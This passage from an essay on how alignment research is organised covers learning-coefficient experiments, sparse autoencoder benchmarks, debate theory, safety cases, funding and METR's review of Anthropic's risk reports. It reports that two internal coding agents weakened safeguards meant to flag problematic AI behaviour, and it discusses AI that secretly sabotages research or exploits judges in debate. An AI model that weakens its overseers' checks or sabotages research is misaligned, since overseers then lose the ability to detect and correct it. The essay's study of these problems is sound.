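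With the first new set, all 100 models learned to count, as the theory predicted. With the second, more models learned the nesting rule, as intended. But when Wang and Murfet measured the coefficients, they found that the extra examples had lowered the coefficient of both rules, and lowered it more for nesting, instead of making counting more complex.

Wang and Murfet could see that this was partly a failure because they had separately measured the quantity in the theory. The models' accuracy alone would have suggested a second success. They suggest that their method may have broken down because it assumes very small changes to the data, and the real changes were large.

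Theorists have since worked out more cases that could help to calibrate the estimator. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact coefficients for certain shallow networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) gives upper limits for a broader class, so an estimate clearly above the limit must be wrong. Theorists have taken new problems from the experiments but haven't yet revised the theory's foundations because of them.

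### More features than dimensions

The second exchange began with the question of why many neurons, the individual units of a network, respond to several unrelated concepts. This makes them hard to interpret. According to the superposition hypothesis, it happens because a network stores more features (internal representations of concepts) than it has dimensions.

A layer that computes two numbers, which we can draw as a point on a page, can represent three features by giving them directions 120 degrees apart. When only the first feature is present, at strength 1, measurements along the three directions give 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the network can ignore the negative values. When the first two are present together, both at strength 1, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both seem weaker than they are. The arrangement works well only if few features are present at once. In 2022 Nelson Elhage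 and colleagues, mostly at the AI company Anthropic, found that small artificial networks learned arrangements like this when features were rare.

If the hypothesis is right, researchers should look for directions instead of neurons. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool built for this, are small networks that rewrite a layer's activations *h* as a combination of directions from a large dictionary *D*. The strengths *z* say how much of each direction to use. Training makes

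‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + *α* Σ|*z*ᵢ|

as small as possible. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises using many directions at once, with *α* setting the balance. One autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 model has about 131,000 directions and uses only about ten of them for a typical token. Researchers then label the directions, usually by asking another AI model what the texts that activate each one have in common.

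In 2024 researchers at Anthropic used autoencoders to extract millions of features from one of the company's Claude models, and turning up some of these features changed the model's behaviour. This raised hopes that developers could use autoencoders to find and control whatever a model had learned.

### How autoencoders did against simpler methods

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders with simpler methods on 500 concepts for each of several layers in two Gemma models. It measured how well each method detected a concept in a text, and how well it steered a model to write about the concept while still following instructions fluently. The detection score is the chance that a method ranks a text with the concept above one without it. The simplest method, difference in means, takes the average activation over texts that contain the concept and subtracts the average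 over texts that don't.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a model in words | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder, with features chosen using labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

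Autoencoders did badly, and even a method that only counted words was better at detection. But the last row suggests that the labels were part of the problem. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the feature for each concept, detection improved greatly, but steering didn't improve.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reached a similar conclusion about detection for cases where researchers had plenty of balanced data. Adding autoencoder-based detectors to a set of standard ones made the results slightly worse.

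Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) offered a partial rebuttal in *Steering LLMs?*. They labelled features by matching them to the tags people had put on posts at Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. With these labels and a separately tuned strength for each feature, steering came close to the LoRA score but still did worse than simply asking the model.

However, Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the fifty best matches that passed their filters. Their results show that some features are useful for controlling a model's behaviour, but a developer worried about a particular concept, such as deception, needs to know whether the autoencoder has a reliable feature for it.

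None of these tests shows whether superposition is real. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), describes it as still a hypothesis for large language models. Autoencoders can find interpretable features even where there is no superposition, and neurons can respond to unrelated concepts even when a network has enough neurons to give each concept its own. An autoencoder's success is therefore weak evidence for the theory, and its failure could be due to the labels or the training.

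The experiments have had more effect on how people use autoencoders. Barez and colleagues recommend them for exploring what a model might contain, and recommend more direct methods when researchers already know which concept they are looking for. They also treat the related assumption that each concept corresponds to a single direction as a useful approximation that sometimes fails.

A different instrument, a method based on singular learning theory, offers some support. Wang and Murfet cite a comparison in which half the patterns it found in one small model matched autoencoder features in a somewhat larger one. The two methods rest on different assumptions, so they are unlikely to share all their errors. Physicists gained confidence in neutral currents partly because different methods agreed, although that agreement was eventually much closer.

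### Why debate might help a weak judge

The alignment method called debate began as an argument from complexity theory. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed training two AI systems to argue for competing answers in front of a human judge. They hoped that lying would be harder than exposing a lie.

A judge with limited time who hears from only one system can settle problems in the class NP, whose answers are easy to check given the right evidence. Irving and colleagues showed that the same judge could settle any problem in PSPACE by hearing from two perfect debaters. PSPACE includes problems such as who wins certain complicated games, and most theorists believe it is much larger than NP.

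Debate gets its extra power from letting the debaters choose what to check. Suppose an answer depends on ten claims, each of those depends on ten more, and so on for ten levels. The bottom level has ten billion claims, far too many to read. But if the answer is wrong, an honest debater can point to a false claim at each level, and after ten choices the judge has only one simple claim to check.

In practice, the honest debater may not know where the mistake is. OpenAI researchers ran into this when they had people play the debaters, and Beth Barnes and Christiano called it the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument of a thousand plausible steps with one hidden error. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is wrong, but if neither side can find the error, an objection to a random step has only a one in a thousand chance of being right.

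### The 2025 revision

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover–estimator debate as an answer. The prover breaks a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability without having to say which is false. The prover then picks one and argues that its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there.

In the example above, the estimator could give every step a probability of 99.9 per cent. If the steps are independent, the chance that all thousand are true is

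0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the judge has no reason to accept the conclusion. The prover would have to show that some of these probabilities were wrong, but can't do so without knowing where the error is.

This protects the judge from obfuscation, but it could also defeat honest provers with long, correct arguments. The proof therefore assumes stability, roughly that small changes in the probabilities of the steps don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. The thousand-step argument fails this condition, because raising each step from 99.9 to 100 per cent would raise the conclusion from 37 per cent to certainty. An honest prover has to find a more stable argument, and nobody knows how many important questions have one.

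Of the three exchanges, this is the clearest case of experiments changing a theory. The original proof was correct, but it assumed perfect debaters. People who tried out debate found that this assumption hid a serious difficulty, and theorists designed a new procedure to deal with it.

### What the debate experiments leave out

Later experiments mostly tested whether debate helps a judge who knows less than the debaters. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues at New York University had people debate questions about stories that the judge could not read in full. Judges were right 84 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent when they questioned a single adviser who might be arguing for the wrong answer. In 2024 Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters on the same kind of question. Human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without debate,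 and model judges 76 per cent, compared with 48.

These are large gains, but the judges were at a disadvantage only because they had not read the story. A debater could often settle the question by quoting a passage, which the experimenters' software could check. The theory is about a judge who has all the information but can't do the reasoning. Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind came closer to testing this case in 2024 by using weak models to judge stronger ones on several kinds of task. Debate beat a single adviser throughout. Compared with letting the judge answer alone, debate helped when the judge lacked a text, but gave mixed results when the judge was only less capable.

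None of these experiments could test stability, because they came before the 2025 proposal and used simpler forms of debate. They also don't show that training would produce debaters nearly as good as the theory requires, or that a judge's mistakes would stay harmless if a debater learned to exploit them. A debater trained over millions of rounds might discover weaknesses in human judgement that didn't appear in a few hundred debates about stories.

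### Safety cases as a shared object

Two posts written around the end of 2024 on forums for AI safety researchers use Galison's ideas to suggest how the field could organise such exchanges. They propose that basic scientists, applied scientists and people in governance should work together on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

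The first post takes nuclear power as its model. American regulators expect designers to show that a reactor's core will be damaged less than once in 10,000 years of operation. To estimate this, engineers trace how accidents could develop. For example, if a cooling pump fails once in a hundred years, and its backup fails one time in a hundred when needed, both will fail about once in 10,000 years, provided the failures are independent. Engineers can defend such numbers because they understand pumps and nuclear physics. The post argues that nobody can yet do the same for advanced AI, and that tests of current models won't be enough without more basic research.

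Under this proposal, each group would use a safety case differently. Applied researchers would build one from tests and measurements. Basic researchers would treat its gaps as research problems. Lawmakers could write it into a standard that regulators could enforce. The post calls the safety case a boundary object and compares it to the radio transmitters of the Second World War, which physicists, engineers and the government all needed for their own reasons.

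It also explains why some theory is hard for others to use. It describes agent foundations as fully concerned with safety but remote from present systems and written in a language that applied researchers can't easily follow. It recommends translations and simpler summaries. Researchers in other fields, such as parts of physics and neuroscience, may also not know which safety problems they could help with.

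That diagnosis is reasonable but incomplete. Singular learning theory relies on algebraic geometry, which few people who train language models have studied. It became useful to them when Lau and colleagues gave them a number they could estimate without first learning the geometry. Agent foundations has produced little that an experimenter can measure in a trained model, so clearer writing alone may not help much.

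The main objection to the proposal is that alignment researchers have no settled quantity for safety that theorists can calculate and experimenters can measure. Abraham, Lorentz and Einstein disagreed about what mass was, but they could all calculate the same quantity and see when a measurement counted against them. In alignment, the learning coefficient comes closest to a shared quantity, but theorists know its exact value only for simple networks, and it measures complexity, not safety. The number of features an autoencoder finds depends on the size its builder chooses. Debate experiments measure how often judges are right, but the theory describes when honesty can win and doesn't predict an accuracy that experimenters could check.

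Without such a quantity, theorists, experimenters and regulators could contribute to the same safety case and never discover that they disagreed. Theorists might read "the model is honest" as a statement about the best strategy in a debate, experimenters might read it as a statement about the rate of false answers, and regulators might read it as a promise.

Physicists and engineers at the Radiation Laboratory didn't need one central number either, which defenders of the proposal can cite in its favor, but they could switch a radar set on and see whether it detected an aircraft. A safety case for a powerful AI system is supposed to convince people before anyone finds out whether the system would cause a disaster, and a system that hasn't failed yet may only have been lucky.

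A more promising approach is to divide the safety case into claims that different groups can test. In 2025 Marie Buhl, Irving and two colleagues sketched a safety case for an AI system that does research inside an AI company and might secretly sabotage that research. The case depends on four claims: that training has made the system good at debate, that this skill makes it mostly honest, that it will stay honest in use, and that its users can tolerate occasional errors. Experimenters can work on the first claim and theorists on the second, while the third needs continued training and measurement. The fourth depends on the job the system is given, and answering it would let the other groups work out how much dishonesty is too much.

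This is still a sketch, and much of the evidence it calls for doesn't exist. But it shows what the groups need from one another, and a failure in any one claim would matter to all of them. Because Wang and Murfet could measure the quantity behind a successful prediction, they noticed that the prediction had worked for the wrong reason. The claims in a safety case need measurements that can expose mistakes in the same way if the case is to do more than collect each group's work in one document.

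## Money, access to models and pace in alignment research

A safety case for an AI system used inside a company requires measurements of that system, and outside researchers need money and the company's permission to make them. Physicists also relied on patrons and on whoever ran the accelerator, but alignment researchers often rely on the same few companies for funding, equipment and the systems they study.

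### Who pays for the work

The dataset of 323 events in the field's history records about $335 million in itemised grants from 2024 to mid-2026. Philanthropists led the early funding, but governments overtook them around 2023. Since 2005, the UK AI Security Institute accounts for $159 million and ARIA, another British public agency, for $74 million. The figures include policy work and training programmes but exclude what companies spend on their own researchers, so they can't show exactly how much went to theory, experiments or tools. They do suggest that the three have different backers.

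Interpretability received only about $1 million of the recorded grants, yet researchers publish a great deal on it, so companies and investors must be paying for most of the work. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own interpretability teams, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups of all kinds, including several that specialise in interpretability. Investors expect a return, so these start-ups have a reason to prefer tools that customers will buy.

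Experiments on the most advanced models happen mostly inside the companies. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the effort OpenAI's researchers put into safety and alignment rose 77 per cent between January and September 2026, the largest absolute rise of any area the company tracked. OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff transfers and the aftermath of a July security incident.

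Theorists rely more on grants. One source is the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK AI Security Institute launched in 2025 for outside researchers of all kinds. According to *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, a UK government press release from February 2026, the first round offered over £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries. The fund also provides computing power and mentoring. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services also back the fund. OpenAI says it wants to support conceptual approaches that people can pursue outside the leading companies.

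The average grant is about £450,000 ($600,000). In October 2026 the median researcher at OpenAI used AI agents worth $2,400 a day at list prices. At that rate, the whole grant would pay for one researcher's agents for about 250 working days. A researcher at the 90th percentile, who used $23,000 worth a day, would spend it in 26 days. List prices may overstate what the agents cost OpenAI, but few outsiders could afford to use agents this heavily.

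Support from any single backer can also disappear. The FTX Future Fund, which drew on a cryptocurrency fortune, gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety in 2022 before the FTX exchange collapsed, and some recipients had to give money back. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a new alignment team a fifth of its computing power over four years, but it disbanded the team the following May.

Theorists come closest to working without anyone's permission, because they need a salary but often don't need access to a model, while experimenters and tool builders need both.

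### What outsiders can examine

A laboratory that ran an accelerator could turn down a proposed experiment, but it couldn't stop physicists elsewhere from studying the same particles. Physicists at CERN and Fermilab, for example, looked for the same neutral currents with different machines. But if an AI company keeps a model's weights (the numbers set during training) to itself, nobody outside the company can build their own instrument to look inside that model.

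| Kind of access | What researchers can do | What they still can't do |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary use of a closed model | Test how it behaves | See its internal computations or how the company trained it |
| Open weights | Read activations, retrain the model, plant a hidden goal in it | Assume that the strongest closed models work the same way |
| Employee-like access | Use internal tools and private records | Publish whatever the company redacts |

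Open-weight models, which anyone can download, make much independent work possible. For example, many of the autoencoder tests used Google's Gemma models, so other teams could repeat the tests. But large models are expensive to run. The second of the two forum posts that apply Galison's ideas to AI safety complained that independent researchers were largely limited to models on the scale of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019.

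Companies also have unreleased models. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) describes mathematical results that OpenAI published on 6 October from an internal model. Mathematicians can check a proof without access to the model that produced it, but alignment researchers need access to find out whether the model deceives people.

### When the owner controls the evidence

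A company that owns a model can decide what others learn about it, and sometimes also writes the standard they use to judge it. For example, a recent dispute about Anthropic concerned how much AI was speeding up the company's own AI research. This matters for safety because faster progress leaves less time to study each new model.

Anthropic publishes risk reports that compare its models with its own early warning threshold. In May 2026, METR, a nonprofit evaluator, found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about risks from automated R&D (METR 2026). Among other problems, the report used a staff survey that METR thought was too small and coarse, and earlier METR research had shown that people find it hard to judge how much AI helps them. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* also notes that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence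 the public couldn't see.

In the public version of its next report, in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but put it below a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate more likely too high than too low, but also called it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement was consistent with that number, but its readers could not tell how close to two the figure was. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models was low, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

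METR also made its own estimate and found that Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). It judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose the redactions and to publish its main conclusions.

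In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic defends secrecy by arguing that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer is to give evaluators the kind of access employees have and let them publish their reasoned conclusions. It also says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff now have workspace and equipment at Anthropic.

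*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges 2026) argues that it is not, because some METR staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, as METR discloses, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. The ties have not stopped METR from criticising Anthropic, since it has published several disagreements with the company. The point about authority is harder to answer. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR would lose the data, and no second team could collect the same data elsewhere, whereas Fermilab's physicists could when they doubted CERN.

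### Which results survive a new model

Physicists often had decades between major changes in their instruments or theories, while alignment researchers may see several generations of models during one doctorate. In 2026, OpenAI produced GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. A finding about one model may be out of date before another team confirms it.

A test of ability stops measuring progress well once models pass nearly all of its tasks. Suppose one model passes 97 of 100 tasks and its successor passes 99. Chance alone could easily produce that gap, so the test can no longer show whether the new model is much better or only slightly better. Researchers call such a test saturated. Anthropic's tests of AI research ability were meant to warn of dangerous progress, but all of them were close to saturation, according to a summary of one of the company's reports on a new model, quoted by the forum user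 wunan.

Tool builders can partly get round this by combining tests. Epoch AI, a research group, does so in its Capabilities Index, which estimates an ability *C* for each model and a difficulty *D* for each test. The expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))),

where *a* describes how sharply the test separates weak models from strong ones. Take *a* = 1 and two models with abilities of 3 and 4. On a test of difficulty 0 they score about 95 and 98 per cent, which is hard to tell apart. On a test of difficulty 4 they score 27 and 50 per cent. As long as some models have taken both tests, researchers can put all the results on one scale and replace old tests without losing the comparison.

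Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Anthropic has progressed about twice as fast on this index since October 2025 as it did before, so the index has outlasted several generations of models. But it measures ability, and alignment researchers have no comparable scale for honesty or hidden goals. A company can also inflate its scores by optimising for the tests in its own version of the index.

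The best documented success within alignment is training from human feedback. In 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues used people's comparisons of short video clips to train simulated robots and game-playing programs. The same basic method later worked on vastly larger language models, because it requires only that people can compare two outputs. A sparse autoencoder, by contrast, describes the activations of one particular model, and builders have to train and label a new one when the weights change. The fact that a method continues to work on larger models doesn't prove that it makes them safe. People may compare outputs badly when a model knows more than they do, which is the problem that debate is supposed to solve.

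Theorists have an advantage here because a theorem remains true when a company releases a new model. The theorem may still stop being useful if its assumptions no longer resemble how companies train their models.

### Research agents and the growing backlog

AI agents now do some of the research. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed, without human help, 46 per cent of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so better agents may not explain the whole rise.

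Agents' success varied greatly with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs and 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models for users. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report from September, says that very little of what agents produced was high-level planning. It predicts that the tasks agents do worst will take up more of researchers' effort and become the main bottlenecks.

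Suppose a project needs eight weeks to produce a result and two weeks to check it. If agents make the first part four times as fast but don't speed up checking, the project takes four weeks instead of ten, and checking accounts for half of the total instead of a fifth. Even if agents produced the result instantly, the project would still take two weeks.

Scientists in other fields already report something like this. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed more than 600 scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, adds that 41 per cent reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses and 44 per cent said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as physical experiments. Of those who saved time, 46 per cent spent more than a quarter of that time checking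 the AI's output. The researchers recruited participants through online panels, so heavy users of AI may be overrepresented.

Theory may speed up most, because computers can check a formal proof. Even so, OpenAI withdrew three of its mathematical manuscripts the day after publishing them because of a sign error, and revised fourteen others the same day. In alignment, a proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from certain assumptions about training, but someone still has to find out whether real training satisfies them. If theorists produce many more such results, experimenters could end up with a backlog like the one in the survey.

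Experimenters in alignment have an advantage over biologists because their experiments run on computers and AI agents can carry out much of the work. They still need computing power, access to models and good judgement about what to test. Researchers interviewed by OpenAI criticised the agents' judgement. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated research ideas that language models had derived from the scientists' own papers. No model spontaneously proposed a null hypothesis, such as that a treatment makes no difference, and automated judges agreed only weakly with the experts. The scientists worked in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science, so alignment could be different. But alignment experimenters particularly need null hypotheses, because they have to consider whether a promising safety method does nothing.

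Tool builders can use agents to write software quickly, but they have to calibrate each tool before anyone should rely on it, and may have to recalibrate it for every new model. Unlike the electrons that physicists studied, agents can also help to build the instruments used to study them, so someone has to check that they haven't weakened those instruments. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI reported in October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

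The three groups probably won't speed up equally. Company teams are likely to gain most in the short run, because they can use models that outsiders don't have and run many copies at once. People who can check results independently will become more important, but they won't necessarily get more money or access.

### One large programme or many small ones

The second forum post discusses whether AI safety should become "big science". It distinguishes programmes that governments direct towards a fixed goal, such as the Manhattan Project, from those that scientists start because none of them can afford the equipment alone, such as CERN, and favours the latter.

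The main argument for a large programme is that its members could share computing power and jointly request access to companies' models. A company would find an institution backed by several governments harder to ignore than a team of three people. Theorists could also work near people able to test their assumptions, and the institution could pay for replications that no single team has a reason to do.

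A public programme would probably need its own computers. In August 2026 OpenAI put extra security restrictions on its Astra models, and the computing power used for one kind of training on them fell by 59 per cent in a week. About 85 per cent of the freed computing power went to other models. Slowing one line of research therefore doesn't automatically leave more computing power for alignment.

Large programmes also have drawbacks. A government trying to win a race might impose secrecy and a narrow goal, and a field that doesn't yet know which dangers matter most could spend years on the wrong one. A single institution for alignment could also lose political support, as the Super Collider did.

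Small groups can try different assumptions at the same time. Suppose ten teams each have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding a method that works. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

A central project with the money of all ten teams would need a 65 per cent chance of success to do as well as they would. But if all ten use the same open-weight model and the same tools, they will tend to fail together, and the real figure could be much lower. Small teams also repeat one another's work and have to negotiate separately with companies for access. The field has many small teams. The dataset lists 24 new organisations in 2024, the most in any year, and many of them had one to five people.

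The post suggests starting with small collaborations and letting them merge into something larger. This would protect variety, but the post concedes that universities are unlikely to mobilise across disciplines now. A gradual merger could easily take longer than several generations of models.

The Alignment Project already uses central money to fund separate research teams. It can give them grants and computing power, but neither will let them look inside a closed model. The strongest case for a central body is therefore that it could obtain access for many teams and let each choose its own questions. To stop companies from withdrawing that access when a team finds something embarrassing, the body would need legal powers or something the companies want.
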